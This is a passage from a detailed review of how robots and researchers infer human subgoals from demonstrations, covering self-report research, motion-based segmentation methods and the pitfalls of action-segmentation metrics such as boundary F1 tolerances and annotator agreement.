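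Both differences are statistically reliable (*p* < 0.001) but small. Chance agreement is high because there are only eight locations and people tend to name central ones, which lie on many of the shortest paths. The excess over chance for the subgoal question would arise if people deliberately went through the location they later named on about one trip in six and chose at random on the rest.

The figures look worse for inferring subgoals from paths. At these average rates, seeing someone pass through a location favors the hypothesis that she would name it as a subgoal, over the hypothesis that it was chosen at random, by 75.4 to 70.5, or about 1.07 to 1. Seeing her avoid it counts against the first hypothesis by about 1.2 to 1. An observer would need roughly 500 such trips, all with the same subgoal, to expect odds of 20 to 1 in favor of a location she would name. The real number would be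 lower, because the averages mix trips where every shortest path contains the location, which provide no evidence, with trips that provide more. But a robot that has seen someone do a task five or ten times cannot reliably infer her subgoals from efficient routes alone.

The experiment probably understates how closely people's subgoals guide them. Participants were still learning the map while they traveled, and they could see some connections then that they had to remember when they answered the questions minutes later. Correa and colleagues asked the questions after the trips because asking about a subgoal first might lead someone to go through it. The analysis also leaves out detours, which are the most informative paths.

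Some other evidence suggests that the reports reflect planning. People who named a subgoal more often, instead of clicking on the destination, took shorter routes (*r* = −0.29), and people moved more slowly at the locations they later named. The correlation might only mean that people who learned the map well did both. The slowing is more suggestive, but the researchers hadn't preregistered that analysis or designed the experiment to measure response times.

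The small excess over chance could also arise because people simply prefer central locations, both when they travel and when they answer questions. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, showed that such a preference can arise without anyone choosing subgoals. They trained neural networks to predict shortest paths on the same 30 layouts. When a trip had several shortest paths, the training data included each equally often. The networks still came to favor paths through locations with high betweenness, even on trips they had never seen. Networks trained on random walks did not develop this preference.

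Li and McClelland also looked for explicit subgoals in a network that could fill in the locations of a path in any order. If we count the first location it filled in as its subgoal, its subgoals did not match people's. So a network, at least, can favor paths that go through people's subgoals without having those subgoals itself.

A useful control would check whether a person's path fits her own answers better than those of other people who learned the same map. If it doesn't, the answers show which locations people generally find central, but nothing specific to her plan. The comparison with random choice can't distinguish these possibilities.

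Another approach is to ask people about their subgoals when their behavior leaves these unclear. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025), a planning system identifies subgoals that a user may have left unstated and works out which questions to ask to confirm or rule them out. The researchers tested it on standard planning problems and left user studies for later. None of these recent studies infers a person's subgoals from a recording and then checks them against what that person reports.

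### Whether people can report their own plans

Asking people for their subgoals is only useful if they know them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the classic case for doubting that they do. In one study, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When an interviewer asked whether position had affected them, virtually all denied it.

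Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, which is closer to task decomposition. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which was no help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

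Nisbett and Wilson conclude that when people explain their judgments and behavior, they mostly rely on general beliefs about what plausibly causes what. But the people in Maier's experiment did know their plan, which was to swing the cord, catch it and tie the two together. They were wrong about where the idea had come from. Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows her own plans at least better than an observer does. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection to the stocking study, arguing that it tests whether people know the causes of a decision, whereas the proper target of introspection is the decision process itself. If so, the woman with the mug could reliably report that she was clearing the table but not why she rinsed the mug.

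Nisbett and Wilson's most useful contribution here may be their standard for self-knowledge. They argue that a person's report must be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation, because such an observer might also guess correctly. In one experiment, people judged another person and reported how much various factors had affected each judgment. Their reports about their judgments of intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the factors' actual effects, but observers' guesses correlated at 0.98. For three other judgments, neither group was accurate.

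The same standard could apply to a demonstrator's list of steps. Researchers could ask strangers to list the steps of washing a mug without showing them the recording. If their lists match the demonstrator's, her report may be accurate, but it adds nothing to what everyone knows. Her report is most informative where it differs from theirs, for example if she says she was getting the mug out of the way before guests arrived.

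For a long time this dispute produced little systematic research. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that no empirical research program was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, even though it was perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed in several ways, such as homes for rent, and then reported how they thought they had chosen. The researchers modeled each person's choices to infer the process behind them and compared it with the report. Accuracy varied a lot, but people were often highly accurate, more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. This is encouraging, but the studies tested how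 people weigh attributes such as rent and location, not how they divide a task into steps.

### Asking after the fact

Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become less accurate and more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what influenced them and fill the gaps with what is plausible. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found forgetting and apparent invention within seconds. Their 24 students solved anagrams, chose between gambles, completed visual patterns and added three-digit numbers in their heads. Sometimes they thought aloud while working, and sometimes they worked in silence and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards.

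When the students had only their answers in front of them, their reports contained fewer statements than thinking aloud had produced, from 25% fewer for addition to 74% fewer for the visual patterns. In the two tasks with a fixed procedure, addition and gambles, they forgot far more of the early steps than the late ones. For addition, 82% of the early inferences were missing, compared with 30% of the final ones. A demonstrator may likewise report the results she reached but forget the small steps in between, which would make her plan look coarser than it was.

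When the students could see the original problem again, their reports became longer, averaging 13.3 statements for addition compared with 10.1 for thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues take the extra statements as a sign that students were working out what they must have thought. They warn that thinking aloud is also an imperfect standard, since it changed the students' accuracy in two of the four tasks.

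Watching a video of her own work can remind a demonstrator of steps she had forgotten. But it also lets her infer a plan from her movements, as any other viewer would. One precaution is to ask her to name the steps both before and after she sees the video, and to treat any she names only afterwards as possible reconstructions.

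## Segmentation by changes in motion

A recording of a demonstrator's movements doesn't depend on what she remembers or how she answers questions. Many robot-learning systems divide demonstrations at changepoints, moments when the statistics of a signal such as speed, force or grip shift. Showing that a changepoint also marks a subgoal takes further argument.

### Thresholds

The simplest methods compare a signal with a fixed threshold. *Symskill* (2025) marks a changepoint where linear or angular velocity crosses a threshold, so a boundary means that something started or stopped moving. In the mug recording, one boundary would fall when the mug leaves the table and another when it comes to rest under the tap. If the woman keeps turning the mug as she rinses it, the second boundary disappears.

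Li and Brock (2026), in *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, cut a recording by gripper state, by whether the contact force exceeds 10 newtons, and at points where the velocity passes through zero. They then drop segments shorter than 2 centimeters. *Concurrent Prehensile and Nonprehensile Manipulation* (2026) instead starts a segment at the first sustained contact between the hand and an object.

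Sensor readings flicker, so these rules need some protection against noise. *NS-VLA* (2026) counts a change in the gripper only if it lasts three frames. *CycleVLA* (2026) runs its gripper rule with three slightly different thresholds and averages the results. Choosing any such setting involves deciding how brief an event can be and still matter.

Threshold methods often take the goal of each segment from another source. NS-VLA starts with a written plan and uses the grasps in the recording to time the steps that need the gripper, matching them in order. If the numbers of steps and grasps differ, it leaves the recording whole. *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025) had demonstrators keep the gripper fully open when moving freely and fully closed when pushing something. This makes the gripper a reliable signal of which they are doing, but only for demonstrators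 who received the instruction.

The choice of features also affects where the boundaries fall. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) describes each action on a computer by 15 numbers and places a boundary wherever the distance between consecutive actions is large enough. Ten of the numbers encode the type of action, with a 1 for the type in use and 0 for the rest. Switching from clicking to typing changes two of them by 1, which gives a distance of at least √2 ≈ 1.41. Moving the pointer across the full width of the screen on its own gives a distance of only 1. Clicking on a text box and then typing in it can therefore count as a bigger change than clicking on two unrelated things. The paper acknowledges that its rule can split a skill partway through for this reason.

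### Hidden modes

A threshold misses changes in the pattern of a movement that leave its speed and grip alone. Niekum, Chitta and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration*, use an autoregressive hidden Markov model, which predicts each observation from the last few and assumes that the rule for doing so switches from time to time:

*y*ₜ = *A*₁ *y*ₜ₋₁ + *A*₂ *y*ₜ₋₂ + … + *A*ᵣ *y*ₜ₋ᵣ + *e*ₜ

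Here *y*ₜ is the robot's pose at step *t*, including how far its gripper is open, and *e*ₜ is random error. The matrices *A* and the size of the error depend on a hidden mode *z*ₜ. A boundary is a step where *z*ₜ differs from *z*ₜ₋₁, meaning a different equation now predicts the movement better.

The model also has a beta process prior, which lets recordings share modes from a common library with no fixed limit on the number of modes. An extra weight on staying in the current mode discourages rapid switching. The model therefore infers both the segment boundaries and which segments share a mode.

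The rule *y*ₜ = 2*y*ₜ₋₁ − *y*ₜ₋₂, which predicts that a hand will keep its current velocity, shows what "the same kind" means. It fits a hand carrying a mug to the sink, one carrying a plate the other way at twice the speed, and one holding still. A sharp turn breaks the rule for only a single step, so the model could treat the turn as one large error and put no boundary there.

Niekum and colleagues acknowledge that their segments are motion categories rather than meaningful actions. They give the example of a small twist of the wrist during a grasp, which can have nearly the same equation as the continuous twisting that drives in a screw.

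To get from motion categories to actions, they look at what came before each segment. Suppose a twist sometimes follows a reach and sometimes follows an insertion. They split the twists into two categories if the two groups relate to different objects, lead to different next segments, or differ significantly in length. This assumes that examples of one meaningful action usually fall into the same motion category, because the procedure can't join different motions that serve the same purpose.

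They tested the method on a robot that partly assembled a small table. In eight demonstrations, a person moved the robot's arms by hand to pick up a leg, insert it in the tabletop and screw it in. The robot then tried the task ten times in new arrangements, with small assists of up to 5 centimeters from an operator. It failed all ten times with the original motion categories and succeeded seven times with the split ones. Adding two demonstrations of how to recover from errors raised this to nine. Context evidently matters when a robot uses the segments, though these results don't show whether the segments match the demonstrators' plans.

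### Transitions that demonstrations share

*Transition State Clustering*, by Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, uses a similar model, in which the next state is a linear function of the current one until the motion switches to a new linear function. It treats each switch as noisy evidence of a boundary. The method collects the switches from all the recordings and groups those that are close in both state and time, without fixing the number of groups beforehand. A boundary is thus a cluster of switches, a situation in which several demonstrators changed how they were moving.

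A switch that appears in only one recording is probably a tremor or a hesitation, and the method can remove it. The review *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021) points out that this approach assumes the demonstrators perform the actions in a partly consistent order. Like compression, the method can discard a step that only one person intended. It can also keep a shared habit, such as shaking a mug before putting it down, even if nobody thinks of it as a step.

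On synthetic data with noise, the method recovered the true transitions 49% more accurately than the alternatives, which included an autoregressive model like Niekum and colleagues'. On 67 recordings of surgical needle passing and suturing, it found 83% of the needle-passing transitions and 73% of the suturing transitions that experts had marked. The researchers had added hand-labeled features showing when an instrument held the needle and when the needle entered the tissue, so some of the evidence about what mattered in the task came from people who already understood it.

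### Where motion and goals come apart

A person can pursue two goals in one smooth motion. Asif and Ziebart, in *Inferring and Learning Subgoal Sequences*, describe a pedestrian who walks to a garbage can, discards something without stopping, and continues to her destination. Her goal changes at the can, but a record of her position contains no explicit sign of the change.

Asif and Ziebart's solution is to model goals directly. For every pair of points on a path, they compute how probable the stretch between them would be for someone heading from the first point to the second. They combine these probabilities over all possible lists of subgoals, which gives each point a probability of being a subgoal. Their method tests whether the whole path is better explained as a series of trips, rather than whether the data after some moment follow a new distribution, as an ordinary changepoint method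 does.

Asif and Ziebart tested the method on pedestrians in a laboratory, concentrating on paths that earlier researchers had discarded as anomalous. On one path, the method inferred a subgoal within arm's reach of a garbage can. A stop at the garbage can is a plausible explanation for the path, though nobody knows whether the person threw anything away. The method also inferred subgoals near the start and end of the path, which they attribute to errors in the tracking software.

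Conversely, one goal can contain many changes in motion. *Learning Forward & Reverse Skills from a Single Unfinished Demonstration* (2026) notes that demonstrators sometimes dwell in one place without moving on to a new part of the task. It also notes that changes of speed are unreliable signs of skill boundaries in work that involves a lot of contact, because the motions are short and noise is relatively large. The woman with the mug might stop to listen to her phone call, adjust her grip and miss the tap on the first try. A velocity threshold could place boundaries at all three points, even though her only goal is to rinse the mug.

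Equipment can cause changes too. *TacUMI* (2026) presents a trigger-operated handheld gripper. Pulling, locking and releasing the trigger disturb the force readings, so the researchers filter out those moments before using the signal. Without the filter, a force threshold could mark the operator's use of the trigger as an event in the task.

Whether viewers treat a pause as a boundary can also depend on what they already know. In *Expert Event Segmentation of Dance Is Genre-Specific and Primes Verbal Memory*, several groups of viewers marked boundaries in sequences of Bharatanatyam, an Indian classical dance. A brief pause with a movement of the arm and hand was the second most common boundary among dancers trained in that form, but it wasn't among the top five for any other group.

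### Motion as evidence of goals

These examples show that motion doesn't determine goals, but it could still be good evidence of them. People usually change what they are doing when their goal changes, and a researcher can measure how closely the two changes coincide.

#### Figure skating

Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2017), in *A Goal Bias in Action*, showed ten skating coaches a silent 172-second video of Michelle Kwan's short program at the 1998 Olympics. The coaches, who could pause and rewind, named each action sequence and marked its start and end. All ten named the same six jumps and spins. They agreed more closely on the ends, where their marks spanned 1.85 seconds on average, than on the starts, where they spanned 3.28 seconds.

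A second set of viewers then did the event segmentation task, pressing a key at each boundary they saw while the video played once at normal speed. They were 25 professional skaters or coaches and 46 novices, half of whom had already seen the video once. The periods the coaches had marked as starts or ends made up 28% of the video. Among the experts, 69% of key presses fell in those periods, compared with 55% for novices who had seen the video and 50% for those who hadn't. On average, viewers detected 4.9 of the six ends but 3.0 of the six starts.

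This is good evidence that people who watch a skater tend to see boundaries where her intended actions begin and end. Nobody asked Kwan about her plan, but the competition rules required specific jumps and spins, so she almost certainly meant to perform them. The competition setting also limits the result, because skaters, unlike people washing up, train to make each element distinct for the judges.

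In the third study, Levine and colleagues played the video backward to 24 new novices. They expected the match with starts and ends to weaken or disappear, but it didn't. These viewers again marked more ends than starts, with no reliable difference from novices who saw the video forward, and most were surprised to learn that it had been running in reverse. Since the apparent end of a jump in a reversed video is the moment when Kwan began it, the viewers were marking as endings the moments she intended as beginnings.

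Levine and colleagues suggest that viewers respond to how well the movements within an action fit together, which doesn't change when the action is reversed. If so, people can use motion to tell where an action starts and ends even when they misunderstand its direction. That supports using motion to find boundaries, but not to infer what someone wanted. Levine and colleagues also say that they couldn't fully separate the influence of perceived goals from that of physical cues.

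#### Improbable transitions

Shim and Thomaz (2011), in *Human-like Action Segmentation for Option Learning*, instead segmented demonstrations by how likely one action was to follow another. They cite psychological experiments in which people watching a stream of small actions picked out larger units by noticing which actions usually followed one another. Their robot watched 18 people handle seven colored objects for twenty minutes each, using 17 small actions, such as stacking a block or pushing a button, in any order. From the 3,772 observed actions, the researchers estimated the probability *T*ᵢⱼ that action *j* follows action *i*. They placed a boundary wherever this probability fell below the average, across all actions, of the probability of the most common next action.

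To test the rule, they asked two more people to perform three larger actions twice each, in any order. These were stacking the blocks, exchanging two hanging objects, and uncovering and pushing the button. The model that pooled all 18 people's data found every expected boundary, but the models based on one person's data did not. Because the larger actions were assigned, this is a small test against a known plan.

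The rule would miss subgoals within a fixed routine. If everyone who arrives at the sink immediately turns on the tap, that transition has a probability near 1 and never gets a boundary, even if reaching the sink was a subgoal. Shim and Thomaz also showed that the resulting skills sped up learning in simulation. The time constant of a curve fitted to the results was about 38 episodes with single actions and 13 with the skills.

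#### Moving a box out of the way

*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) provides the evidence that bears most closely on the demonstrator's own goal. Suppose a person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the box in storage, or she may have moved it only because it was in the bowl's way. The sequence of actions is the same in both cases.

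Huang and colleagues filmed people cooking in a mock kitchen, with an assigned goal for each task. The tasks covered every combination of two ingredients, two steps that an object could block, three blocking objects, and whether the goal included moving the blocking object to a new place. Four demonstrations of each of the 24 tasks gave 96 videos.

Their method tracks the objects and starts a new segment when a different object moves. For each segment, it compares two possible purposes, such as "in storage" and "out of the way". Each purpose *g* gets a likelihood based on how efficiently the object's path achieves it:

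P(path | *g*) ∝ exp(−C(path) − C(end → *g*)) / exp(−C(start → *g*))

C(path) is the cost of the path the object took, and the other two terms are the costs of the best paths to *g* from the object's final and starting positions. If the box ends up both in storage and out of the way, C(end → *g*) is zero for both purposes and C(path) is the same for both, so the comparison depends only on the cost of achieving each purpose from the start. The formula favors whichever purpose was harder to achieve.

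For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for each 10 centimeters of movement, the box had to move 20 centimeters to clear the way for the bowl, and storage was 55 centimeters away. The likelihood ratio is then exp(5.5 − 2), or about 33 to 1, in favor of storage, because she moved the box much further than she needed to for the bowl. If storage was only 10 centimeters away, the ratio is exp(2 − 1), or about 2.7 to 1, in favor of clearing the way. In both cases the evidence comes from the layout of the kitchen and the bowl's later path, since the shape of the box's path cancels out. Someone who carried the box to storage simply because there was room there would look as though she wanted it there.

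The table compares the method with several alternatives. The second column shows the F1 score on the blocking object, and the third shows how often a method recovered the whole assigned goal exactly.

| How the method infers the goal | F1 for the blocking object | Whole goal correct |
|---|---|---|
| Takes everything true in the last frame | 0.53 | 0% |
| Recurrent neural network trained on the videos | 0.47 | 17% |
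| Takes every result that the actions achieved | 0.57 | 24% |
| Uses statistics from training videos | 0.54 | 26% |
| Judges each path against the task result alone | 0.35 | 29% |
| Compares the task result with clearing the way | 0.76 | 47% |

Considering a second explanation for each movement makes a large difference, and the correct answers come from assigned goals instead of an observer's opinion. But more than half of the inferred goals still contained an error. The method also assumes that the demonstrator is trying to make her goal clear, which is reasonable for someone teaching a robot but not for someone clearing a table while on the phone. Because it infers the final goal, it leaves out intermediate results that only served a later step, such as having the bowl on the stove before serving the food. Those may well have been subgoals in her plan.

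### Adding signals to images

Recent systems combine motion signals with images. *M2R2* (2025) uses vision together with force, torque, the position and velocity of the robot's hand, and the width of its gripper. It divides recordings into actions better than methods that use only vision, probably because a force sensor immediately detects events that a camera may not show, such as a screw tightening.

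Extra signals can settle some physical ambiguities. Li and Brock point out that different constraints, such as a hinge and a flat surface, can produce similar motions. People who know a task well also touch things as little as possible, so their demonstrations contain little force information. Li and Brock's robot therefore repeats the demonstrated path while making small exploratory movements to find out what gives way. The complete system, which also learns from human corrections, succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven tasks. This kind of exploration can show that a door turns on a hinge, but not why the demonstrator opened it.

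*Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata, 2025) tests whether proprioception, a robot's data about its own position such as joint angles, helps a model that handles both images and text. The study used 22 recordings of a person operating a simulated robot, 10 of opening a door and 12 of moving a cereal box into a bin. Every 20 frames, GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote a caption from the image alone or from the image plus the joint angles, the gripper's opening and the hand's position.

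The method then converts each caption into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar each caption is to the next. It places a boundary wherever the similarity is below a threshold (0.65 in the examples), so a boundary marks a change in the description of the motion. Door recordings average 580 steps, or about 29 captions, and the method can't place a boundary more precisely than the 20 steps between captions.

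With the motion data, the captions included directions such as "downward" more often, and the method produced more segments, especially at high thresholds. Suzuki and colleagues judged that the results matched human intuition, but they didn't score them against labeled boundaries. More segments aren't necessarily better, because a caption that changes from "moves down" to "moves up" can create a boundary in the middle of a single attempt to turn a handle. Suzuki and colleagues report that caption wording sometimes caused wrong boundaries.

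*Enhancing Reusability of Learned Skills for Robot Manipulation* (2025) records where the robot's operator looks and treats each period of gaze on one landmark as a separate subtask, which it then divides into reaching and fine manipulation. Gaze may reflect the demonstrator's plan more closely than hand movement does, because people tend to look at what they are about to use. But gaze can also miss a subtask. For example, the woman on the phone might still rinse the mug while looking out of the window.

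### Separating the two readings

A method that follows regularities of motion and a method that follows goals will often give the same boundaries. Telling the methods apart requires recordings in which motion and goals vary independently.

| Recordings to compare | If the method follows motion | If the method follows goals |
|---|---|---|
| Same motion, different goals | Same division | Different divisions |
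| Same goal, different motions | Different divisions | Same division |

In the first comparison, the hand movements should match but something else in the method's input should differ, such as the layout of the room or what happens next. Otherwise the recordings could be identical, and no method can divide identical recordings differently. For the second comparison, the same person could wash a mug with her left hand, with her right hand, and with a deliberate pause in the middle.

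Huang and colleagues came closest to running the first comparison. Their 24 tasks form 12 pairs that differ only in whether moving the blocking object was part of the goal. But the paths within a pair could differ, so the test held the type of action fixed but not the motion itself. The researchers also scored the inferred goals, not the placement of boundaries.

None of these studies ran the second comparison with assigned goals, but Niekum and colleagues' table assembly hints at the result. When the robot missed its grasp on the table leg, a person showed it how to grasp again. When the leg was too far away, the person showed it how to pull the leg closer first. All three ways of grasping the leg had the same goal, and the method represented them as separate branches that rejoined once the robot held the leg. The point where the branches rejoin is better evidence of a subgoal than the changes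 of motion along each branch, because the demonstrators reached it in different ways. But nobody can screw in a leg without holding it, so every demonstrator would pass through that state whether or not she thought of it as a step.

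## Agreement with human-marked boundaries

Krishnan and colleagues tested their method against marks that experts had made on recordings of surgery. Most research on dividing video into actions uses this kind of test. People mark where each action starts and ends, and researchers score a system by how closely it matches the marks. They usually call the marks the "ground truth", but that term overstates their reliability, because the marks record how viewers divided the activity, and viewers often disagree.

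### Four scores for the same division

*Temporal Action Segmentation* (Ding, Sener and Yao, 2022) surveys research on cutting long videos into named actions and gives formulas for the three usual scores. A fourth score is based only on boundaries.

- Frame accuracy is the share of video frames to which the system and the annotator give the same label.
- The edit score compares the order of the actions and ignores their timing. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list of actions into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100.
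- Overlap F1 counts a predicted segment as correct if its overlap with an annotated segment of the same action exceeds a threshold, usually 10%, 25% or 50%. The overlap is the time that the two segments share, divided by the time that at least one of them covers.
- Boundary F1 ignores labels. It counts a predicted boundary as correct if an annotated one lies within some tolerance, such as two seconds.

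Both F1 scores combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Both count at most one prediction as correct for each annotated segment or boundary.

Suppose a five-minute video shows someone making a pancake. She spends ten seconds on each of six steps, such as cracking an egg and spooning in flour, and then 240 seconds on frying. A system that labels the whole video "fry pancake" finds none of the six boundaries, but it is right for 240 of the 300 seconds, so its frame accuracy is 80%. It lists one action and the annotator lists seven, so its edit score is 100 × (1 − 6/7), or about 14. Its only segment overlaps the frying by 240/300 = 0.8, which counts as correct at the 50% threshold. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/7, so the overlap F1 is 0.25.

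Now take a system that names all seven steps in the right order but places every boundary four seconds late.

| Score | Whole video as one segment | Right steps, every boundary four seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| Frame accuracy | 80% | 92% |
| Edit score | 14 | 100 |
| Overlap F1 at 50% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Boundary F1, tolerance of 2 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary F1, tolerance of 15 seconds | 0 | 1 |

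The two systems score almost equally badly on overlap F1, because a four-second delay reduces the overlap on five of the short steps to 6/14, or 0.43. But anyone who wanted to know the steps of the recipe would much prefer the late system.

Long actions inflate frame accuracy in real datasets too. In Breakfast, a set of videos of people making breakfast, Ding and colleagues found that frying a pancake fills 639 times as many frames as taking butter, the rarest action. *OTAS* (Li, Xue and Xu, 2023) shows a Breakfast video in which one method missed more than 80% of the boundaries but still reached a frame accuracy of 57%, because cutting fruit dominates the video. *What Actions are Needed for Understanding Human Actions in Videos?* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and Gupta, 2017) reports a similar calculation for Charades, a set of household videos that last about 30 seconds each. A program given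 the actions in each video, but not when they happened, would have scored 56.9% on a frame-by-frame measure of precision, about five times the score of the best system at the time.

Lea, Flynn and colleagues (2016) proposed overlap F1 in *Temporal Convolutional Networks for Action Segmentation and Detection* to deal with problems like these. They wanted a score that gives a ten-second action the same weight as a four-minute one, penalizes systems that chop an action into fragments, and tolerates small shifts in timing that may only reflect differences between annotators. The allowable shift depends on the length of the action. For two segments of equal length, a shift of a third of that length brings the overlap down to 50%. In the pancake example, a 50% threshold therefore allows a shift of 80 seconds for the frying and 3.3 seconds for cracking the egg.

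### Segments without names

A system that discovers skills without labels produces numbered segment types, so researchers must match these types to actions before computing frame accuracy or overlap F1. They usually do this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing that maximizes the number of frames on which types and actions coincide. Unmatched types count as background.

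The agreement score depends on how many videos must share one pairing of the system's types with the human-labelled actions. Suppose type 1 covers the rinse in one recording of someone washing a mug and the walk to the sink in another. If each video gets its own pairing, type 1 can mean "rinse" in one and "walk" in the other, and both count as correct. If all recordings of the same activity share a pairing, at least one of those matches counts as wrong. A single pairing for the whole dataset is stricter, since a type must keep its meaning across activities such as washing up and making coffee. Ding and colleagues note that pairing by video gives the highest scores. A high per-video score shows that the system can tell the parts of one recording apart, but it is little evidence that the system recognizes the same part when it comes up again, which a reusable skill requires.

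The algorithm also gives a system the highest frame accuracy that any one-to-one naming could earn, because it uses the annotators' labels to choose the names. Some comparisons help the system further. Li and colleagues gave three of the methods they tested the average number of actions per video, so those methods didn't have to work out how finely to divide the videos.

### How loose a boundary score can be

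Boundary F1 can be computed without naming the segments, but it requires a tolerance for how far an inferred boundary can be from a marked one. Li and colleagues object to the usual choice of 5% of the video's duration, which is 15 seconds for a five-minute video. They compared several published methods with their own, OTAS, which looks for sudden changes in the whole image and in the objects a person is handling. They also included a baseline that cuts every video into equal parts, using the average number of actions. The table gives their scores, as percentages, for 50Salads, a set of videos of people making salads, with the finer of its two sets of labels.

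| Method | Frame accuracy | Boundary F1, tolerance of 5% of the video | Boundary F1, tolerance of 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts | 33.1 | 78.4 | 22.9 |
| CTE | 43.7 | 41.9 | 11.8 |
| TW-FINCH | 66.5 | 70.2 | 19.2 |
| ABD | 71.8 | 70.8 | 40.5 |
| OTAS | 72.4 | 71.1 | 53.1 |

On the loose score, dividing each video into equal parts beats every method in the table without using the video's content. Li and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, because the steps of making a salad happen to take about the same time. The spacing of the cuts may be enough to explain it. A 50Salads video contains 19 actions on average, according to *A Generalized & Robust Framework For Timestamp Supervision in Temporal Action Segmentation* (Rahaman, Singhania and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen equal parts put a cut every 5.3% of the way through, so practically every moment of the video is within 5% of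 a cut, wherever the annotators placed their boundaries. The baseline can lose points only when cuts and boundaries can't be paired one to one, as when a video has more boundaries than cuts or two boundaries can only be matched to the same cut.

The coarser labels divide the same videos into fewer actions, so the cuts are further apart. With these labels, splitting each video into equal parts scored 64.0 on the loose measure, below OTAS at 72.7 but still above CTE and TW-FINCH.

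Li and colleagues recommend a fixed tolerance of two seconds, which seems a clear improvement for long videos and puts OTAS well ahead of the baseline. But cutting a video into equal parts still beats CTE and TW-FINCH under the strict score, so a strict tolerance alone isn't enough to show that a method has found anything in the video. A paper that reports boundary F1 should also report the score for equal cuts.

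The 5% rule makes more sense for short clips. Li and colleagues cite Shou, Lei and colleagues (2021), *Generic Event Boundary Detection*, as an example of the convention. Shou and colleagues' benchmark, Kinetics-GEBD, consists of clips about ten seconds long, for which 5% is half a second. They report scores for tolerances from 5% to 50%. As a control, they took the boundaries found by a simple untrained method, shuffled them among the videos, and scored them again. At 5%, the method's F1 was 0.396 with the original boundaries and 0.336 with the shuffled ones. At 50%, the scores were 0.564 and 0.561, so boundaries from a different video did almost as well. A detector that they trained on the human marks scored 0.625 at 5% and 0.870 at 50%, well above the control at both tolerances.

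Two years after OTAS, researchers still used the relative tolerance for such clips. Hwang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Event Boundary Detection via Denoising Diffusion*, call F1 with a relative tolerance the basic measure for the task. They propose changing how many answers a system may give.

### How closely people agree

Two people's markings of the same video can be scored against each other in the same way as a system's markings are scored against a person's. In *Trespassing the Boundaries*, Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017) collected five annotations for each of several actions filmed with a body-worn camera. The annotators knew only the name of the action, such as "wash cup", and had to mark its start and end. Their segments overlapped by 0.63 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22. Two ten-second segments that start 2.3 seconds apart have an overlap of 0.63.

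Moltisanti and colleagues found larger differences in datasets that other researchers had published. In one of them, a segment labeled "cut pepper" shows a single slice and lasts three seconds. Another segment with the same label runs from picking up the knife until the whole pepper is in pieces, and lasts 80 seconds.

Sigurdsson and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark actions again in videos that already had annotations. The new marks overlapped the old ones by 72.5% in Charades and by 58.7% in MultiTHUMOS, a set of sports videos. Agreement was higher for longer actions, since a one-second error reduces overlap more when the action is short. The workers also differed more over ends than starts, with median errors in Charades of 1.4 seconds for ends and 0.9 seconds for starts. Levine's skating coaches differed more over starts, perhaps because the end of a jump is clearer than the end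 of an activity like watching television.

Because of these figures, Sigurdsson and colleagues checked whether the ambiguity made the datasets useless for comparing systems. They recomputed the scores without the stretches around each boundary. The scores rose by about one percentage point, less than the average gap between systems, and the ranking didn't change. So imprecise marks can still be good enough to rank systems by how closely they match the annotators.

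Rahaman and colleagues had five annotators label 50 Breakfast videos and found that the annotators' start times for the same action had a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. They also trained a model on one labeled frame per action in 50Salads. Its F1 score at 25% overlap was 47.7 when the frame came from the middle of the action and 12.5 when it came from the start. They take this as another sign that labels near boundaries are ambiguous.

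### Why there is a ceiling

A spread of 1.5 seconds limits the score that anyone can get against one annotator's marks. If the marks for each start are normally distributed around their average position, the gap between two annotators' marks has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 seconds, and the two marks are within two seconds of each other about 65% of the time. A system that always predicted the average position would be within two seconds of a given annotator's mark more often, about 82% of the time.

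OTAS's strict score on Breakfast was 44.5, well below this ceiling. But the calculation assumes that everyone marks the same actions, and differences in granularity lower the ceiling further. For the mug, the two-step and three-step divisions are both correct, but scoring one against the other gives a boundary F1 of 0.67 because the three-step division adds a boundary at the sink. Scoring either against the division by grip gives 0.

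Even a single annotator may not divide tasks at a consistent level of detail. In the Breakfast annotations, Li and colleagues found that taking a knife was a separate step from smearing butter but part of the same step as cutting a bun. This inconsistency may be one reason why volunteers who ranked several divisions of the videos preferred, on average, those made by OTAS to the official annotations.

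Shou and colleagues tried a score that ignored granularity and treated a finer version of the same division as correct. They abandoned it because wrong boundaries could pass as a finer division of the right segments, so good and bad results got similar scores.

### What instructions add

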